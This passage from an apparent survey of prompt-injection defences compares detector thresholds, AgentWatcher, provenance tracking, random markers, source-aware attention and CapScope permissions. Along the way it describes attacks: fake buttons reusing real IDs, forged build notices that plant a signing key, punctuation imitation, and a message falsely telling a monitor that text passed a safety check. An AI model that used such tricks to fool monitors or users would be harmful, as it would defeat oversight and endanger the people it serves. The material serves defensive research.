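Some losses, such as a stolen password or a recorded conversation, are hard to value in money. An operator can instead calculate how many false alarms a stricter threshold avoids for each additional attack it misses. Judging whether a missed attack does more harm than that many false alarms is easier than deciding what a password is worth. In the example, moving from a 1% to a 0.1% false-alarm rate avoids about 9,000 false alarms but misses about 29 more attacks, so the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about 305 false alarms.

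### Detectors that change places

The calculation is only as accurate as the detection rates used in it, and these can vary with the kind of text. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (May 2026), Akinrele and Gowda trained several detectors on 694 prompts and compared them on four test sets. They also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner, without further training.

RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models, trained here as classifiers. The "rules" add points for signs of an attack, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or a label like "system:" that imitates a role tag. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless texts.

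| Test set | Best macro-F1 | Most attacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training sources | RoBERTa, with or without rules | RoBERTa with rules, 96.0% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa | RoBERTa with rules, 58.8% |
| Injections and the NotInject look-alikes | Word counts | DeBERTa, 60.0% |
| Standard injection benchmark | Sentence embeddings with rules | LLM Guard, 33.3% |

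No detector ranked first throughout, and on three of the four sets the top detector differed between the two measures. LLM Guard caught the most attacks on the standard benchmark but none among the look-alikes at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Adding indicators for typical attack phrases made a detector worse on the set with look-alikes. When it only counted words, it caught 23.2% of the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. With the indicators, it caught 1.1%, probably because NotInject's harmless texts contain the same vocabulary.

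The exact order on that set is uncertain. One per cent of its 339 harmless texts is about three texts, and DeBERTa's 60.0% is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. A fourth run might have changed which detector came first. The study therefore gives operators better reason to test detectors on their own text than to adopt any that came first.

### What the software does after an alarm

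Much of the cost of a false alarm comes from the response, which an operator can often change more easily than the detector.

A warning lets the text through and tells the user about it. This causes little disruption, but it protects only users who notice and understand the warning.

Asking for approval pauses the action until someone confirms it. The approval request should show the original text and its source. In the attacks by Choi and colleagues, coding agents asked for permission, but their explanations repeated the false record that had misled them.

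**Quarantine** withholds the suspicious passage and lets the agent continue without it. A false alarm then does harm only if the task needs that passage, which it often does. In one AgentDojo test, dropping every output that PIGuard flagged would have made most of the tasks fail.

A **second check** sends flagged text to a slower, more accurate detector, and the system acts only if that detector also flags it. For example, the résumé study's main detector first checks for tiny type and text that matches its background. Only about 2% of résumés go on to a language model, which reads only the suspicious excerpts. Zhang and colleagues report that this detector takes an average of 1.35 seconds and costs $0.0001 per résumé, and that 86.1% of its alarms are correct. Their other detector uses a model to compare every page image with the extracted text. It takes 24.8 seconds and costs $0.0134 per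 résumé, and 92.7% of its alarms are correct.

The first filter also helps the second check by raising the base rate. Hidden text was in about 1% of all résumés but in roughly half of those that reached the language model. In the million-text example with a base rate of 0.1%, the first filter passes on 10,940 texts, 950 of them attacks. If the second check catches 90% of these attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless texts, it catches 855 attacks and raises 200 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real attacks rises from 8.7% to 81%, while overall detection falls from 95% to 85.5%.

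The 2% figure in that example is doubtful because the harmless texts that reach the second check are those the first has already wrongly flagged, such as articles that quote attacks. The second check may well flag them too. An operator should measure the second check's false-alarm rate on these texts, since its rate on ordinary harmless texts will probably be lower.

If a second check is available, the first filter can have two thresholds. It passes texts with low scores, blocks those with very high scores and sends the rest to the second check. Akinrele and Gowda connect this to research on selective prediction, in which a classifier sends its uncertain cases to a more expensive model or a person. If a perfect second check cost 5 cents, the payment system above should use it whenever the chance of an attack was between 0.0025% and 99.75%. The range is narrower for a real check because it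 makes mistakes.

### AgentWatcher as a second check

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, April 2026) describes a detector that suits this role. After an agent proposes an action, the detector finds the outside text that most influenced that action and asks a second language model whether the text contains an injection.

The first stage uses attention weights. Let *C*ᵢ be a token of the outside text. The software averages the attention that all tokens of the proposed action give to *C*ᵢ, over every head and every layer. It then proceeds as follows:

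1. It slides a window of 10 tokens along the outside text and averages the attention scores in each position.
2. It takes the window with the highest average and adds the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it.
3. It repeats this until it has three passages that don't overlap, up to 630 tokens in all.

The small window adds surrounding text because attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, rather than on a whole instruction. This makes the monitor more likely to receive the full instruction. The attention scores can come from a model other than the agent's own, so the method also works for agents that run on closed models. Wang and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to get the scores.

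In the second stage, a monitor model with 4 billion parameters receives the passages, a one-sentence summary of the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules. The rules describe ten signs of an injection. The tenth is "Posing as a system-level message that should not belong in the context". For agents that use tools, further rules list exceptions, such as instructions the task requires or text from a source the user named. The monitor writes a short explanation, answers yes or no, and copies out any injected text.

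The tenth rule covers forged reminders in any wording and doesn't rely on a list of templates. But the monitor has only the text to judge whether a message belongs where it appears. Some software appends genuine reminders to tool results, and these might match the rule as well as forged ones do.

On 200 AgentDojo cases, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attacks succeeded 22% of the time without a defence. With AgentWatcher, they succeeded 1% of the time in one attack format and 0% in another. When there was no attack, the agent completed 71% of tasks with AgentWatcher, down from 73% without it. Across seven agent models, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time with AgentWatcher, and task completion fell by one to four percentage points.

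Wang and colleagues don't report detection or false-alarm rates for these tests, and the figures they do report can't substitute for those rates. The fall in attack success from 22% to 1% suggests that AgentWatcher stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have worked, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining attacks AgentWatcher detected. The two-point drop in completed tasks may reflect a low false-alarm rate, but it doesn't include false alarms on tasks the agent would have failed anyway.

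Selecting passages in the first stage made little difference on AgentDojo, where results were almost the same when the monitor read all the outside text. It helped more on some long inputs, such as code files, where it cut the success rate of plain injected instructions from 10% to 3%.

On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with more legitimate instructions in its data, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 48.3% of its tasks. In one false alarm, a user wanted to buy a pencil set, and her inbox contained an email from her friend Alice. The email asked her to buy a light bulb and gave Alice's account name and password for the payment. The monitor flagged it for requesting an unrelated purchase with someone else's account.

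At that point, the agent was confirming a code to pay for the pencils, not buying a light bulb. The monitor is instructed to report any injection it finds, even if the agent's action is correct, so it can halt a harmless action because of text that the agent ignored. An operator who mainly wants to stop harmful actions could change that instruction, but more injections would then go unreported.

Each check took 8.2 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. At that speed, the 74,000 follow-up checks that Kale and Vishwanath projected per million outputs for their improved probe would take about a week. Wang and colleagues recommend checking only risky actions. For a coding agent, these might include running shell commands, publishing code or opening credentials, but not reading files or running tests.

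### Sources that keep scoring just under the threshold

An attacker who can see whether a message got through can keep sending new versions until one does. Each failed or weak attempt may score just below the threshold, so a detector that evaluates each message separately misses the pattern.

Munirathinam built a tracker for this. It counts a text as a near miss if its score falls within a set distance below the threshold. For each source, it keeps a running average *m* that gives recent texts more weight:

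*m*(new) = *λx* + (1 − *λ*)*m*(old)

Here *x* is 1 for a near miss and 0 for any other text, and *λ* determines how quickly old texts lose their influence. The software lowers the threshold for a source when the source has sent enough texts and *m* passes a limit, which was 0.3 in the published test. It restores the normal threshold after a waiting period without near misses.

In the test, the normal threshold was 0.7. One source sent ten texts that scored 0.65, and all ten passed. The detector then blocked that source's next text, which scored 0.63, but passed a text with the same score from another source. This confirms that the software works as designed, but it doesn't show how often the tracker would catch real attackers or block honest users.

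The idea fits the expected-cost rule. If a history of near misses makes it more likely that a source is hostile, the base rate for that source is higher, and a lower threshold is justified. But some honest sources have the same history. Suppose 40% of the passages in a security newsletter score between 0.6 and 0.7 because they discuss attacks, and 1% score higher. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the newsletter's false-alarm rate from 1% to 41%. The waiting period doesn't help, because the newsletter keeps producing near misses.

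If the software treats a whole forum or mail domain as one source, an attacker can post a series of borderline messages there and make the software block other people's posts, but if it tracks each account separately, the attacker can open new accounts. Sending the source's borderline texts to a second check would harm honest users less than blocking the source, and the operator would still learn about the probing.

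### Attackers who adapt

Most benchmark attacks come from people who weren't trying to beat the detector under test. Detectors miss far more attacks when the attackers know how the detector works and adapt to it. In one of two earlier studies Munirathinam cites, such attackers got past each of eight published defences more than half the time, and the other study reported success rates above 90% against twelve defences. Munirathinam's own alignment detector went from catching nearly every attack in a small test to catching none.

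AgentWatcher held up better in its developers' tests, which used code-completion tasks. Automated searches for wording that would fool both the agent's model and the monitor succeeded 6% to 8% of the time, compared with 55% to 60% without a defence. One hand-written attack imitated a system message, falsely telling the monitor that the text had already passed a safety check. It succeeded 4% of the time. Wang and colleagues caution that withstanding strong adaptive attacks remains very difficult, and later attackers may put in more effort than the developers did.

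If a detector and its threshold are both public, an attacker can score drafts privately and send only one that passes. Munirathinam assumes that attackers know a detector's code, thresholds and benchmark results, but not what an individual installation has recorded, such as its near misses. Choosing a private threshold helps a little, though an attacker who can observe alarms may still be able to estimate it.

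A published false-alarm rate can remain a fair guide for as long as the legitimate text stays similar, but an operator should treat the published detection rate as the best case against an attacker who has studied the detector. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", and the same is true of setting a threshold.

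An operator can allow for this by working out how far detection could fall before the detector stopped being worth its cost. That point is where

*d* = (1 − *π*)*f* × *c*(false) / [*π* × *c*(miss)]

For the payment system with a base rate of 0.01%, the detector has to catch at least 50% of attacks if its false-alarm rate is 0.5%, but only 10% if its false-alarm rate is 0.1%. If each alarm triggered a 5-cent second check instead of blocking the payment at a cost of $20, a detector with the 0.1% false-alarm rate would need to catch only 0.025% of attacks, provided the second check detected the attacks passed to it.

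## Checking where a message came from instead of how it reads

An attacker can keep rewording a message until a detector passes it, but no rewording changes where the message came from. The main objection to detecting imitations by resemblance starts from this fact:

1. A system message is genuine because the system sent it, whatever its wording.
2. The software that assembles a conversation knows the source of each piece of text when the text arrives.
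3. The software can record that source, called the text's provenance, and give each text only the authority that its source has.
4. It therefore has no need to guess the source from the wording.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that tracks where the values in an agent's actions come from, also relies on the fact that an attacker chooses the wording of an injection but not the source through which it enters the agent's data.

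It is hard to dispute that a system notice is genuine only if the system sent it, however well or badly it is worded. But almost everything an agent reads comes from outsiders, and most of it is harmless, so a record of the source shows which texts lack authority but not which ones someone wrote to deceive. That hardly matters if the software can stop text without authority from doing anything that requires it. The case for checking the source instead of the wording therefore depends on how reliably the software can identify the source and whether it can enforce limits based on it.

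### What the software knows about the source

In simple cases, the software has enough information to identify where a message came from. The code that writes a reminder can label it as its own, and the program that fetches a web page can label the text as coming from the web. A voice platform can check whether an app has ended its session by reading a field in the app's reply. The chatbot plugins that accepted a conversation history from the visitor's browser could have kept their own copy on the server.

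Tool output is harder to trace because it often mixes sources. A program that fetches a shop's web page gets the shop's text and its customers' reviews in one file, often with no reliable record of who wrote which sentence. The program can label the whole page untrusted, which is safe but also covers the parts the agent needs to rely on.

The software can also lose track of a text's source after the text arrives. Data-flow tracking is meant to prevent this by labelling each value with its source and copying the label to everything derived from it. Choi and colleagues tested one such system, CaMeL, against attacks that forged authors, records and other data. In its normal mode, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded, because a bug dropped the label when a second model extracted values from tool output. In strict mode none succeeded, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared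 with 86.5% without a defence.

Another way to trace a value is to look for its text in earlier sources. *AGATE* (2026), a defence that judges an agent's actions partly by where their material came from, reports that these content-based checks have trouble when the agent rewrites a value or when an action reuses legitimate content.

### Removing reserved tags

The simplest way to make reserved tags a reliable sign of where a message came from is to delete them from outside text before the model receives it. The blogger who found the Antigravity flaw recommends this in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. If the application removes every copy of its reminder tag from fetched pages, any such tag left in the conversation must have come from the application. This removes little from legitimate pages, except those that discuss the tag.

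Deleting exact copies isn't enough, because inexact ones can also work. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 data in which the attacker's text imitated the punctuation between fields. The attack succeeded 43.3% of the time with curly quotation marks instead of straight ones, and 38.8% of the time with dollar signs instead of quotation marks. A filter therefore has to remove many characters, which also occur in web addresses and file paths that the agent needs.

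The table shows the drawbacks of this across six models. It also includes random markers, an alternative that leaves the outside text intact. The web data described page elements such as buttons.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, JSON | Harmless questions answered correctly, JSON | Attacks that succeeded, web | Harmless questions answered correctly, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31–43% | 81–85% | 33–100% | 98–100% |
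| Punctuation removed | 0–3% | 68–72% | 0–27% | 67–81% |
| Random markers, attacker doesn't guess | 0–3% | 74–84% | 0% | 98–100% |
| Random markers, attacker guesses correctly | 0–3% | 74–84% | 60–100% | 98–100% |

Removing tags also doesn't stop messages that work without them. The Antigravity attack still worked without the tag, though less often, and a sentence such as "this app has now closed" contains no tag to remove.

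### Markers that outsiders cannot guess

The software can make its own markers unpredictable, instead of removing copies of them, by adding a random string to them each time it runs. Choi and colleagues found an example in web agents, which give each button on a page an identifier so that the model can specify which one to click. Three agents numbered the buttons in order, so an attacker could post a product review describing a fake "Read More" button with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent that tried to click "Read More" then bought the product. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which used random identifiers.

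Choi and colleagues' markers had six characters. If each is a lower-case letter or a digit, there are 36⁶ possibilities, so a single guess has about one chance in 2.2 billion of being right. The last row of the table shows why the marker must stay secret, at least for web pages.

The markers worked less well in complete agents. They reduced the success rate of data-injection attacks from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell slightly, from 86.5% to 83.3%. Many of the remaining attacks added a false entry to a list, such as an extra payment in a bank history, and the agent included it in the total even though it lacked the right marker. An ordinary program that read the same data and did the sum would not have made this mistake.

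A genuine label doesn't help if the model ignores it, and models probably will if they judge a text's role largely by its style. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) tested random markers placed around untrusted text on Llama-3-8B. The success rate fell from 32.5% to 15.8% on one set of injections, but rose from 17.2% to 26.6% on another set made up of maths problems.

### A source signal inside the model

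Zhang, Huang and Gu solve this by changing the model so that it receives the source separately from the text. The application gives each token a number: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's earlier output, 2 for the user and other trusted text, and 3 for untrusted text. An outsider can't set this number by typing it, because it isn't part of the text.

The number affects how much attention the model gives to each earlier token. If *r*ᵢ is the source number of the token being processed and *r*ⱼ that of an earlier token, the score that determines the attention is

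*a*ᵢⱼ = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ)/√*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

The first term is the usual measure of how relevant token *j* is to token *i*. *B* is a table of 16 numbers, one for each pair of sources. Before the final stage of training, the researchers set *B*'s entries to a large negative number where the model's or the user's tokens attend to untrusted ones, and to zero elsewhere. Attention weights are proportional to exp(*a*), so an entry of −5, for example, would cut an untrusted token's weight relative to the others to e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of what it was.

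After this training, injections succeeded against Llama-3-8B 0.7% of the time on test data built like the training data, and at most 0.03% of the time on three other sets. The final stage of training without the source signal gave 0.8% on the first set and 0.3% to 8.6% on the others. Setting *B* to zero in the finished model raised the rates to between 68% and 90%, so the protection came mainly from *B*. Two automated attacks with full access to the model succeeded less than 2% of the time, compared with about 50% on the unprotected model.

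These figures depend on unusually helpful labels. For the training examples and the matching test, the researchers inserted an injection into a trusted document and labelled only the injection as untrusted. Developers of a real application wouldn't know where the injection is, so they would have to label the entire web page as untrusted, and the model would then suppress the page along with the attack. The researchers acknowledge that the model also suppresses legitimate text with this label. They suggest suppressing mixed sources only moderately and using a content detector to find the passages that need stricter treatment, which means judging the wording again.

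### Keeping authority outside the conversation

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that any such separation inside a model will be complete. According to the news site The Record, the agency says training a model to tell instructions from data imposes a distinction that the technology lacks. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls language models "inherently confusable" and tells designers to manage the remaining risk through the system around the model.

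One way to check where a message came from is to have ordinary software decide which messages and actions to allow. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a monitor for agents that keep stored notes and can delete files. Before a note reaches the model, the monitor checks the note's signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. Before the agent deletes a file, the monitor checks that the agent's access token covers the file's location.

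The monitor rejected all 750 notes that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. It also stopped all 83 attempts to delete files outside the permitted area. In 34 of those attempts, the path looked acceptable but led outside that area through a link, so checking only the path's text would have allowed them. Leong presents these results as a test that the code works, not as an estimate of how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

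A signature check stops notes that don't imitate system messages, which a detector of imitations shouldn't be expected to catch. In one of Leong's experiments, all ten model services acted on a casual request to delete files when the monitor was absent, though the request only gave a reason and claimed no authority. But the monitor can't determine whether an authentic request is a good one. In 31 of 42 trials, an intermediary with a valid token got files in the permitted area deleted.

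### Permissions fixed before the agent reads anything

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that limits what each agent may do instead of labeling text. It sets the outer limit before the agents have read any outside text.

In their example, a developer asks for a fix to failing tests in a project's login code. A coordinating agent tells one sub-agent, the runner, to run the tests and another, the patcher, to edit the code. An attacker has planted a test file that prints a notice in the style of the project's automated build system. The notice says that a signing key has changed and gives a new key to write into one of the source files. With that key in place, the attacker could forge logins. The notice mentions no suspicious command or protected file, and the runner has no way to tell it from a real one.

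CapScope works in four steps:

1. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and freezes it as the limit for the whole task.
3. When the coordinating agent delegates a job, it requests permissions for the sub-agent, and the code drops any that exceed the limit.
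4. Before every tool call, the code checks the permissions of the agent making the call.

A permission is a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is a kind of action (reading a file, writing a file or running a command) and *φ* is a test of the action's details. An agent may carry out an action of kind *e* with details *a* only if it holds a permission (*e*, *φ*) for which *φ*(*a*) is true. For a file, the code resolves any links in the path, then checks whether the path lies inside a certain folder. For a command, the code checks each part separately, so permission to run a test suite doesn't extend to a second command joined to it.

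In the example, the runner may read and run tests but may not write files, so the code blocks it from changing the key. A single policy for the whole task would have allowed the change, because the patcher needs to write to the same folder.

Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three alternatives on five small Python repairs. They tested injections in five places: the project's README, an instruction file for agents called AGENTS.md, a skill file (a stored prompt for the agent), a code comment, and the test output. Each injection asked for an ordinary-looking action that the repair didn't need. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 75 runs per system, all with the same model.

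| Permissions | Repairs completed | Attacks carried out | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 72 of 75 | 47 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 70 of 75 | 46 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for each task | 68 of 75 | 33 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 68 of 75 | 3 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The model was still easy to mislead. Under CapScope, it proposed the attacker's action in 34 runs, but the code allowed that action in only three of them. The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because it covered familiar dangers, while the attacks involved routine project work.

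Attacks through AGENTS.md, which the software loads automatically, succeeded in 3 of 15 runs, while attacks through the other four places succeeded in none of 60. Bouras and colleagues trace such failures to permissions broader than the job required, and to injected text that influenced how the coordinating agent described a job, which in turn affected the permissions the sub-agent received. By the rule of three, no successes in 60 independent runs would still allow a true rate of up to 5%. These runs repeated the same five tasks, so they may not be independent, and the true rate could be higher.

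CapScope took more than twice as long as an unrestricted agent, partly because the model often retried the attacker's action after a refusal. Seven repairs failed. In two, the initial prediction left out a permission the patcher needed. In two others, the runner proposed the right fix but couldn't write it, and the job wasn't passed to the patcher. The last three reached the time limit, although the tests passed by then.

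The attacks in this experiment favoured the defence because they called for actions the repair never required. An injection that led the patcher to add a weakness to the file it was already repairing would stay within the patcher's permissions. Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope doesn't prevent misuse of a permission an agent legitimately has. CapScope also can't stop the runner from passing on the false notice. If the notice ends up in the final report, the developer might change the key herself.

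### Signals for listeners

People can use a message's source to judge it only if they notice the source and know what it means. Google Assistant's launch phrase, special sounds and distinct accent were meant to let users hear where a message came from, but the 2018 study by Zhang and colleagues found that apps could reproduce all of them. A developer could reproduce the accent just by entering text as the app's name in Google's testing tool, because the assistant would read the name aloud.

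A random marker wouldn't solve this, since a listener can't check a string of characters by ear. The light on the device is a better separate channel because a recording can't reproduce it. However, most of the users surveyed didn't rely on the light, and someone in another room can't see it.

Many users also didn't know there was a distinction to look for. Major, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, surveyed 237 people and found that they often mistook third-party apps for Alexa's own functions. Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Really Know Alexa?*, found that most of the users they surveyed didn't understand the security implications of talking to third parties through Alexa.

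In *SkillFence*, Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (2022) avoided the need for a signal by controlling which apps could answer. They had gotten an app called "Phitbit" through Amazon's review, though they never published it. When a user says "open Fitbit", the assistant can't tell the two names apart by sound. SkillFence, a browser extension, checks which websites the user visits and which phone apps she has installed. If she uses Fitbit's site, and that site links to an Alexa app, SkillFence enables that app and disables others with similar-sounding names.

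In a test with data from 116 users, SkillFence selected the right app in 90.83% of cases, with a false-acceptance rate of 19.83%. Among the apps it selected, the number of times Alexa opened the wrong one fell from 17 to 0. SkillFence finds similar names using a version of edit distance on their sounds, so even this identity check relies partly on resemblance, and its threshold trades security against convenience. The check also ends once an app starts, so an app the user chose can still say a false goodbye. Hooda and colleagues therefore recommend using SkillFence with the Skill Response Checker.

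### Where resemblance still matters

Software doesn't need to score how closely a message resembles a system message if it can identify the message's source and control what happens next. A server that keeps its own conversation history doesn't need to judge whether a visitor's version sounds authentic. An agent without permission to write files can't write one, however official the request looks. Forged role tags don't need scoring either if the model receives the real role boundaries through a signal that outsiders can't produce, and reliably follows that signal.

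When software can't decide from the source alone, it can check the wording too. *Agent-Sentry* decides most cases using rules about where values came from, and uses a language model only for the 3.1% of actions that the rules leave unclear. A template list could serve as a similar second check on a web page that mixes trusted and untrusted text, or on text read by an agent that already has the permission an attacker wants.

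Some manipulation escapes both methods. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a research paper that describes itself as the best work in its field and so gets a better review from an AI agent. The agent may know where the praise came from, and the praise doesn't resemble a system message.

How closely a message resembles a real one matters most when the target is a person. When ChatGPT's answer contained a false account notice, the answer was correctly labeled as ChatGPT's, so checking its source would have raised no alarm, but comparing the notice with real ones might have raised one. A voice platform can use the Skill Response Checker in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues designed it partly so that the assistant could have sounds and phrases of its own. Listeners can recognize the assistant by a reserved sound only if the platform stops apps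 from copying it, which requires comparing what apps play with the original.

To detect a false goodbye, the platform has to check both the session field and the wording, because a quiz that has just asked a question also leaves the session open. If the wording is a goodbye but the session is still open, the user has probably been misled, and the platform can close the session itself.
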